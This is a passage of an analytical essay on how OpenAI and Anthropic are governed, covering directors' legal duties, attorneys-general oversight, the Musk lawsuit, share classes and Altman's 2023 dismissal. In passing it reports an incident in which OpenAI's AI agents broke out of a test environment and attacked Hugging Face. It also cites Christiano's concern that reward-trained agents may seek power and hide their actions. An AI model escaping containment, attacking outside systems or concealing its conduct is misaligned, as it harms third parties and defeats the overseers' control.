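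People without shares cannot sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, because under Section 365 directors owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Other lawsuits are possible. Patients harmed when somebody used an AI model to attack a hospital might sue the developer for negligence, and governments can enforce safety laws. The Not For Private Gain coalition points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework. But none of these plaintiffs could argue that the directors had given too little weight to humanity's interests.

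Investors therefore control access to the courts, as the pessimists argue, but would gain little by suing, as Fried and Reiter argue. A low threshold for suing might still produce nuisance suits, and directors dislike being questioned under oath even in cases they expect to win. A board's easiest defence is to keep a careful record of having considered all three interests. It can do that whether it launches or waits, so the threat of a suit gives it only a weak reason to hurry.

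### The nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general

The Foundation's directors serve a mission and have no stockholders to balance against it. They also owe duties to "the public beneficiaries" under paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. They may raise money, hold shares and want the business to do well, provided all this is for the sake of the mission.

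The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, "i.e., 'all of humanity' in the case of OpenAI". California's attorney general also has authority, because his office supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated.

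An attorney general can go to court, but in OpenAI's case those of Delaware and California both preferred to negotiate. Kathy Jennings of Delaware reviewed the restructuring for about a year and hired an investment bank to advise her. Her influence came mainly from her power to object. California's agreement gives its attorney general continuing access, including quarterly meetings with senior people at the company, and the right to bring disputes before a San Francisco court. He may also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions. Most charities face far less oversight. Enforcement is still left to elected officials who have many other duties and depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. According to the California agreement, the attorney general relied solely on OpenAI's information and representations.

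Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million, tried to enforce the mission without them. By the time he sued in 2024, he also owned a competitor, xAI. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had breached a charitable trust by turning the organisation towards profit, and had unjustly enriched themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

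After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to reject both claims on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Musk testified that he had understood what was happening only later, but FindLaw reports that OpenAI offered evidence that he had known by 2021. The jury's verdict was advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

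The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI's leaders had broken it. The jury also did not decide whether Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, had helped them, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff disqualified him from relief, as the defence had argued. Musk said he would appeal. An appeal over timing could revive the case, but it would not by itself establish what OpenAI's directors owe to the mission.

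The verdict does not prevent an attorney general from acting. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. Because he agreed not to object to the restructuring, he would probably need a new reason to sue, such as a broken promise or evidence that OpenAI had misled him.

### The rule that removes investors from safety decisions

The attorneys general obtained a rule for OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, that goes much further than the PBC statute. Under paragraph 8 of the California agreement, the company's charter must require its board "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment. For most business, OpenAI Group's directors balance three interests, as any PBC's directors do. Anthropic's directors have the same three-way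 balance, and its prospectus describes no comparable exception for safety.

The rule relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change the board's ordinary powers. A stockholder could object that section 365 requires a PBC's board to balance investors' interests with other interests, and that a charter cannot cancel part of a statute. OpenAI could answer that investors bought their shares under this charter and knew its terms. With so little case law on PBCs, it is hard to say who would win.

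A more practical difficulty is deciding which issues count as safety matters. Postponing a launch for more testing plainly does. Choosing how much computing power the testers get, or whether to sign a contract with the Pentagon, is harder to classify. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had never explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security". If the directors treat a decision as commercial, investors' interests become relevant again.

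The rule also allows the argument that an early launch serves the mission, and a director who accepts that argument will vote the same way as one thinking of the share price.

The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this rule because of the company's security failures in 2026, above all the July incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice but much weaker evidence that directors considered investors' financial interests, since a board that considers only the mission can also misjudge a risk or never hear of it. Showing a breach would require minutes, emails or testimony about the directors' reasons.

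### People who sit on two boards

The leading case on people who sit on two boards, as most of the Foundation's directors do, is Weinberger v. UOP, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. Signal owned just over half of UOP, a manufacturer, and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal directors who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's information to work out that the purchase would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24 a share. Signal offered $21, and nobody showed the study to UOP's other directors or its minority stockholders. The court held that a person with two directorships owes undiluted loyalty to both companies, so the two men's duty to Signal did not excuse their failure to tell UOP.

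OpenAI's rule removes most of this difficulty on safety and security, where both boards must consider only the mission, but the difficulty remains in matters of money. For example, OpenAI has proposed that leading AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not made clear whether its stake would be new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. If the company issued new shares, every owner's percentage would fall slightly, and the Foundation's would go from 26% to about 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its holding would fall to 21% and the other investors would lose nothing. A person on both boards would have a duty to the Foundation to try to avoid the second outcome, and also a duty to treat the company's other stockholders fairly.

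Directors chosen by an investor can face a similar conflict. In re Trados, a 2013 Court of Chancery decision, concerned a software company backed by venture capital funds. The funds held preferred stock, which entitled them to be repaid before ordinary stockholders. The board, which included several of the funds' people, sold the company for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million, the preferred stockholders $52.2 million and the ordinary stockholders nothing. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found that the funds' partners on the board had divided loyalties, because they also owed duties to their funds, and that the board had not dealt fairly with the ordinary stockholders. He still found for the directors and awarded no damages, because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

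The usual remedy is recusal. In Weinberger the court mentioned total abstention and bargaining by an independent group as options for dual directors. Both need enough directors who sit on only one board, and at the Foundation only Kolter and Christiano do. If the other nine withdrew from a decision about the government's stake, these two would have to decide alone. On the company's board nobody would be left to vote, because all of its directors also serve the Foundation. Recusal also often excludes the people who know the business best, because they sit on both boards.

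OpenAI relies instead on the yearly training that the attorneys general require, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Under paragraph 21 of the California agreement, the training is meant to ensure that the directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That describes the duties of the Foundation's board well, and those of the company's board on safety. On other business, Delaware law still requires the company's directors to consider investors, so a good trainer would have to explain which rule applies to which decisions.

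### The release decision, role by role

Invented figures make the differences easier to see. Suppose that two more months of testing would cost the developer's stockholders $3 billion. If the company launches now, the unexplained fault has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident that the testing would have prevented. The accident would cost stockholders $50 billion and everyone else $400 billion. The expected accident cost of launching now is therefore $0.5 billion for stockholders and $4 billion for everyone else.

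A director of an ordinary company must inform herself about the danger. Delaware's courts also expect boards to monitor the risks most central to their business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. On these figures, an immediate launch leaves stockholders $2.5 billion better off. The director may count harm to outsiders if it would lead to lawsuits or lost sales for the company, which the $50 billion already includes. She may not vote for the delay purely to benefit the public, and she may not have the company break a safety law because the fine would be smaller than the profit.

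However, the 1% estimate is very uncertain. If she honestly thinks the chance is 6% or more, the delay pays for itself, because 6% of $50 billion is $3 billion. The testers cannot yet explain the fault, so a court would be unlikely to find 6% unreasonable, and she can probably vote to wait.

An Anthropic director can reach the same vote without raising the estimate. He must consider the $4 billion of expected harm to other people as well as the stockholders' loss, and together the accident risks come to $4.5 billion, more than the delay would cost. But the statute does not require him to add the sums this way. He may decide that customers would gain a great deal from having the model now and vote to launch, though he must still consider all three interests. If a rival that would benefit from the delay had promised him a job, he would have a conflict of interest and should not vote.

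An OpenAI Group director must ignore the $3 billion, and also the $50 billion that an accident would cost stockholders. She must weigh the danger to humanity against whatever humanity would lose by getting the model two months later. She may consider lost revenue if she sincerely thinks it would weaken the company's later safety work, but not its effect on the share price.

A Foundation director on the Safety and Security Committee works under the same restriction. The Foundation would bear 26% of the stockholders' loss, or $780 million, which it could otherwise give away. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule seems to exclude that loss as a financial interest. A director could argue that the grants are part of the mission, and the agreement does not settle the point. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance,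 though the public does not know what the delays cost.

Anthropic's trustees have no vote on the release, but they can ask for the testers' report afterwards and decide whether to keep the directors they elected. A trustee could properly want to replace a director who had never read the report, but would find it harder to justify replacing one who had read it, weighed all three interests and chosen to launch.

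The testing group does not have to consider the $3 billion. It may recommend a two-month delay if its contract allows recommendations, but it may not publish the company's secrets to force one. Unless the contract gives the group a way to reach the board, the executives who commissioned the report may decide whether the directors see it.

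## Who appoints, pays and removes the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic

Because the law leaves directors much discretion, their votes on a risky model depend a good deal on who chose them and who can dismiss them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit's board appoints and removes the directors of the business, and most of the nonprofit's board members are also directors of the business. Anthropic divides the powers between a trust and its seven founders. Ordinary investors do not hold these powers at either company.

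### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group but appoints and removes all of its directors. In the autumn of 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them made up the company's entire board. Those nine can therefore vote on whether to remove one of their own. If a simple majority decides, the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, need four of the nine to vote with them to remove a company director.

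The nine also largely decide whether Kolter and Christiano keep their seats, since directors of a nonprofit like this one fill vacancies and can usually vote a colleague off. Sam Altman sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect in October 2025, so he had a vote on who would supervise him as chief executive. Many chief executives sit on their own boards, but stockholders can usually replace a board that is too friendly to management. OpenAI's other shareholders can remove at most three of the nine in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

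The attorneys general of California and Delaware wanted a few of the Foundation's directors not to serve on the company's board as well. Their agreements with OpenAI bar the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from the company's board. They also gave the Foundation one year to have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not sit on that board. The deadline was in late October 2026, a few weeks after Christiano joined.

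### How OpenAI decides on a release

An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Altman or someone he designates then makes the first decision on the release. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation's committee can still require changes or halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

The committee needs the power to act even when a model has crossed no threshold, because OpenAI writes the thresholds. Suppose the thresholds cover only help with biological weapons and hacking, and the testers report that a model works around its operators' limits for reasons nobody understands. The executives might correctly conclude that the model has crossed no threshold, but the committee could still hold it back for two months.

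The executives' decision to launch stands unless the committee steps in, so the committee has to hear about any problem beforehand. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors see about safety and security. Christiano attends them as a non-voting observer. Neither man will learn there of a problem that the executives have not told the board about. The Not For Private Gain coalition found no sign that the committee has its own staff to look for such problems.

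The committee's membership overlaps with the company's board too. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If the last three still serve, they sit on both boards, while Kolter and the newly arrived Christiano sit only on the Foundation's. By law, all five must consider only the mission when they decide about safety. But the three who sit on both boards will have helped approve the business plans that a delay would disrupt, and they can outvote the other two.

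### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation

Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began. After serving as an Anthropic trustee, he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he also joined its Safety and Security Committee.

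In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he had come to see a meaningful risk of catastrophe "in the very near term". OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though Christiano thinks this could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their successors, and he believes this loop might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade.

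Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward. Christiano fears this could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing, and he thinks recent incidents have made the fear more than theoretical. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these estimates were subjective.

He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that he hoped to offer the committee expertise. He listed slowing development as one of the steps a company could take by itself. He also wanted outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour and results that they could verify.

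A director with these beliefs is unlikely to object to losing two months of sales to find out why a model evades its limits. By appointing him, the Foundation accepted a member who says publicly that the company isn't yet doing enough. His effect on the committee's decisions is harder to predict, because he has one vote there and none on the company's board.

Christiano did not discuss government work in his statement. If he does any while he is a director, he will need to recuse himself from the government's dealings with OpenAI, because he would otherwise be helping the government test models whose release he oversees for the Foundation. Recusal would remove that conflict but deprive the government of an experienced researcher's help with one of the most important developers.

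### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic separates voting rights from the right to share in profits by issuing five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these classes alongside the October prospectus.

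| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
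| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all public investors combined. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

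If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder had left and the other six split evenly over a proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes were in favour, 60% of the Class F votes would also count in favour, and the proposal would pass. Public investors have real influence only when the founders disagree in this way.

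The Class F share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full voting power, so if only three founders were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. The Standard reports that after the share expires, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Investors unhappy with the directors they had elected might then need up to three years to replace them all.

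The founders' control does not depend on keeping their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder who gave away 98% would still have a say over the Class F share. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

Large business partners have given up votes in return for their stakes in the company. Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12% of Anthropic. But a contract can give a funder influence that its shares do not. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, so a director might worry that delaying a launch would make the company miss the target and lose some of the money. Gad Weiss had this kind of leverage in mind. Anthropic is also paying for chips with $42 billion of notes to Broadcom,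 which accrue 9% interest, or almost $3.8 billion over a full year on that sum.

### The trustees and the directors they choose

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had four trustees and an empty seat in late October 2026. Lichtenberg names them as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. Shah was the only one left of the five trustees who started in 2023.

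Two of the original five trustees left because of other jobs. Jason Matheny, who heads the research institute RAND, resigned in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with its policy work. Christiano resigned four months later to join the government. Resigning is the surest way to end a conflict between two posts, since nobody has to decide which meetings the trustee should miss. But these resignations also removed two people who knew more about AI risk than most of their possible replacements.

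None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Fontaine's think tank advises on national security policy much as RAND does, so his presence suggests that the trustees have no firm rule about outside work. Kevin Frazier called the choice of five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

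The trustees have not always used their power to elect directors. According to loops, they had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board by early October, but their fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three that summer, he could have broken the tie in favour of his own side, which the trustees could have prevented by filling the seat.

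Accounts of the prospectus differ on how freely the Trust chooses its four directors. Stokel-Walker writes that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated summary of a CTV News report, the Trust elects only three by itself. It also nominates a seventh director, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee.

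Both accounts are probably right. The condition HeadTopics describes is too specific to be a likely mistake, and it fits the cover of the October prospectus, where Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. If so, the Trust has four seats but needs consent to elect or remove the director in one of them. Anthropic could have changed this before it listed in November, so confirming it requires the final charter.

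The condition would matter most in a serious dispute. If the trustees decided that the chief executive was taking reckless risks and wanted a board that would replace him, they could appoint three new directors themselves. The founders' votes decide another three seats, so the seventh director would have the deciding vote, and the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent. HeadTopics reports that the founders will probably control the committee.

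Daniela Amodei already sits on the nominating committee. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. According to The Standard, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power and has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. The Trust's authority over the board has therefore allowed a founder to help decide whether one of the Trust's candidates may serve.

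Requiring consent is defensible. Two sides that do not fully trust each other often agree on a neutral person to break ties, and the Trust's designers worried about reckless trustees as well as timid ones. A seventh director accepted by both the trustees and the committee might be less likely to take sides. But if the trustees and the committee could not agree on a candidate, the seat might stay empty, and the Trust would lose its majority until they did.

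### Who can delay a release at Anthropic

The Trust influences a release through the board, and it is unclear when the board has to be involved. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, left some of the most important decisions to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. If they decided to go ahead with a model after assessing its capabilities, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trustees before proceeding. This would have let the board and trustees object to the decision but not veto it.

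A board can overrule its chief executive even if no policy says so. Four of Anthropic's seven directors could order the two-month delay, and could dismiss the chief executive if he refused. Liddell and Narasimhan, as the safety and risk committee, could recommend the delay, but they would need two more votes to order it, and the executives could argue their case to the other directors before the vote. OpenAI's committee can halt a release by itself, but Stokel-Walker describes no such power for Anthropic's.

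The trustees get advance notice of some events. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell them before it transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else or before a majority of its shares changed hands, presumably to give the Trust's directors time to prevent the transaction. An ordinary launch sells customers access to a model without handing over the model itself, so it isn't clear that one would have triggered this duty. The trustees can ask for information about a launch, but only if they know there is something to ask about.

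### Who can end the Trust

In the design that Morley and colleagues described, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms, arguing that outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) still described investors as having the power to change the Trust without the trustees' agreement in June, when Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing.

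The version of the company's charter that loops read in October did not contain that power. It allowed the Trust's stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders consented. loops inferred that any way of ending the Trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement, which was private. A separate voting agreement, which may commit the Trust to choosing directors in certain ways, was also private. loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought that the listing might make them public.

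The new share classes have probably moved power from investors to the founders and employees. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. His reading would explain why Anthropic created the Class E shares, which give employees no profits and a vote only on limited matters.

Public investors probably also cannot end the Trust alone, because Class A shares never carry more than 49.9% of the general votes. If the rule required, say, three-quarters of those votes, the founders' 50.1% would be essential, and they would need another 24.9%, or about half of the Class A total. The founders' support might not be essential if the trust agreement counted each holder's economic stake instead, because together they own only about 10% of the company. Mowshowitz's reading makes that kind of count less likely. His account is good evidence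 but not proof, because "overrule" need not mean "abolish" and Anthropic was free to amend the preliminary prospectus he was reading.

If he is right, the founders have gained a power that the Trust's designers gave to stockholders. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter had valued that power as protection for investors against reckless trustees. Investors now depend on the founders for that protection. The change removes one threat to the mission, because impatient funds can no longer join together to remove the trustees when a delay becomes expensive. But the two founders on the board are also Anthropic's chief executive and president, whom the trustees are supposed to be able to check.

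Much would then depend on the employees. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission and might refuse to vote against trustees who had asked for more testing. But they usually own shares or options and work with the founders every day, and most have probably never met a trustee. Trustees who expected the employees to side with the founders might give in to the founders, as they might once have given in to investors.

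Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone else obtained the Class T share. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit, even if the new holder didn't care about the mission. But those provisions leave directors wide discretion, and the new holder would presumably choose directors who would use it differently.

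### Pay, shareholdings and other jobs

Anthropic's trustees do not gain when its shares rise, and HeadTopics reports that they cannot sell the Class T share. But a trustee who needed a fee for the work would have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever paid it, so a large fee would create a conflict of interest even though the trustee owned no stock.

The founders on Anthropic's board have far more at stake. At the end of September, Dario Amodei had about 245 million Class A shares, including some options, and Daniela Amodei had about 241 million, according to Financial Express. His were worth about $23.8 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. If a launch raised that price by 10%, he would gain about $2.4 billion on paper. He has pledged to give away four-fifths of his stake, but the gain on the remaining fifth would still be nearly $480 million. Most of the rest would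 go to causes he supports, and that might matter to him almost as much.

None of Anthropic's founders has sold much of their stake. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the seven together sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, at $83 each. The sale brought them just under $2 billion and was about 1.4% of their holdings. Delaware law lets the Amodeis vote on a launch despite the shares they still hold.

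External directors of listed companies usually receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic must now report each year what it pays each external director, so outsiders will see how much a director stands to gain from a higher share price. A fee that would matter little to Hastings, who is a billionaire, might be one that another director is anxious to keep.

OpenAI Group has no such duty while it remains unlisted. The Foundation has to list its directors' pay in its annual tax return, but its 2026 return is not due until well into 2027. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company like OpenAI governs itself because such a company does not have to publish much.

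Directors can also profit from OpenAI's success through other companies. At the time of the restructuring, Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, also ran Sierra, which builds customer-service agents partly on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, whose Poe service offers access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. Such a director may want a better model to reach his own customers soon, even if he owns no OpenAI shares. He can leave the room when the board discusses a contract with his company, but almost every new model affects such a business, so a strict recusal rule would exclude him from the release decisions that the board most needs to oversee.

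## What happened when directors acted against investors

In two well-documented cases, directors openly defied investors who could not remove them. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's tried in 2021 to stop sales of its ice cream in Israeli-controlled territory, but the Israeli seller now has the right to sell it there indefinitely.

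### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's business was a limited liability company controlled by its nonprofit parent. Microsoft held 49% and had committed up to $13 billion, but no investor chose any of the directors. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and, according to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI had advised every investor to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman by video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them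 and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

Microsoft learned only moments beforehand that OpenAI's board was firing Altman. It publicly backed Murati's team but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

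That director was probably right about the law, because the board's duty was to the nonprofit's purpose. Sutskever confirmed in testimony, reported by CTech, that the directors even discussed letting Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A board could consider such a merger if it saw the company as a means to safe AI.

On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

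By Wednesday the board had agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Pressure from staff and capital

No court ordered the directors to reinstate Altman, and no investor had the votes to replace them. But if 700 people had left, the board would have kept full legal control of a company with about 70 employees. Those who left would have continued building advanced AI at Microsoft, whose directors had no comparable mission. Even a director who cared only about OpenAI's mission could have had good reason to reinstate Altman.

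Microsoft made the employees' threat credible by giving them somewhere to go, whether or not its chief executive, Satya Nadella, demanded Altman's return. Nadella testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had made no such demand and had been trying to stabilise the company. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he also said that Microsoft had made plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary.

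The employees also had money at stake. The press reported at the time that Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Such sales let people at an unlisted company turn shares into cash, and this one would probably have fallen through if employees had left en masse. That doesn't prove that they signed for the money, since many were loyal to Altman and the directors had given them little explanation for removing him. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup".

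Sutskever's change of mind is hard to attribute to money alone. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he had collected evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty for a year before the vote. He also disclosed that by November 2025 his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion. A large stake would have given him a reason to oppose the dismissal, yet he voted for it. The stake may have influenced his reversal three days later, but so may the prospect of the whole staff leaving. He testified that he had avoided the internet that weekend and at first knew nothing about the employees' revolt or Microsoft's plans.

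### Whether the dispute was about safety

OpenAI's new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that they had rushed, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond to their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

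*Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (OODA Loop, 2024) notes that OpenAI published only a summary of the report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the report's conclusions against the evidence. By the time the board received it, most of the directors under review had been replaced and Altman was running the company again. The finding about discretion is easier to believe than the rest because it favoured the directors who had left.

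The former directors' testimony in 2026 supports much of this account. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley listed the board's concerns about Altman as complaints from senior managers, resistance to oversight and lies. She said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Altman disputed these accounts, telling the court he had not been trying to deceive the board. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* quotes him as regretting "the misunderstandings".

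McCauley also connected trust with safety. She had believed OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure if its leaders kept the board informed, and she thought the stakes for safety were about to rise. Toner testified that the mission was "deeply related" to safety and that safety had lost priority as the for-profit business grew, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*.

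A part-time director usually learns from executives whether a model has passed its tests. If she can't believe them, she can't oversee safety, even when she has no complaint about a particular model. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers had supplied and that the jury never ruled on.

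The directors therefore seem to have had a reason connected with safety, but there is little evidence that they were trying to stop a particular product. OpenAI's employees revolted over the loss of their leader, so the revolt is weak evidence of how staff would react if a board wanted a delay, such as two more months of testing.

Fried and Reiter nevertheless see the events of 2023 as a defeat for the mission as well as a danger to investors. Altman stayed, while Murati and Sutskever, whom they describe as among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Neither gave their new company a board of mission guardians, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. OpenAI later dissolved her team, and according to the *OpenAI Report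 Card*, the company has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years.

The dismissal did not cause all of this. Altman would have remained chief executive if the directors had done nothing, and commercial pressure might have ended the safety teams anyway. The clearest loss to the mission is that three directors willing to challenge him gave up their seats. Sutskever's new company says it works on safe advanced AI, so his departure may have hurt OpenAI more than it hurt the public. In a 2024 article that Time quotes, Toner and McCauley wrote that self-regulation would prove unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives".

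### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker with progressive politics, was performing poorly when the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an eleven-seat board with nine independent directors, who would choose their own colleagues and successors. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block some uses of its trademark. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who oversaw the employees.

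The arrangement sometimes worked as its designers hoped. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and conflict with the mission, and by the board's account Unilever dropped the plan.

The peace ended with a dispute over Avi Zinger, who had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel had captured in 1967. Activists began urging the board to stop those sales around 2014, and in 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept supplying them. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

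On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had the authority to object to the licence but did not control the company's website, and the chief executive had added the promise against their wishes. They told NBC that it did not reflect their position.

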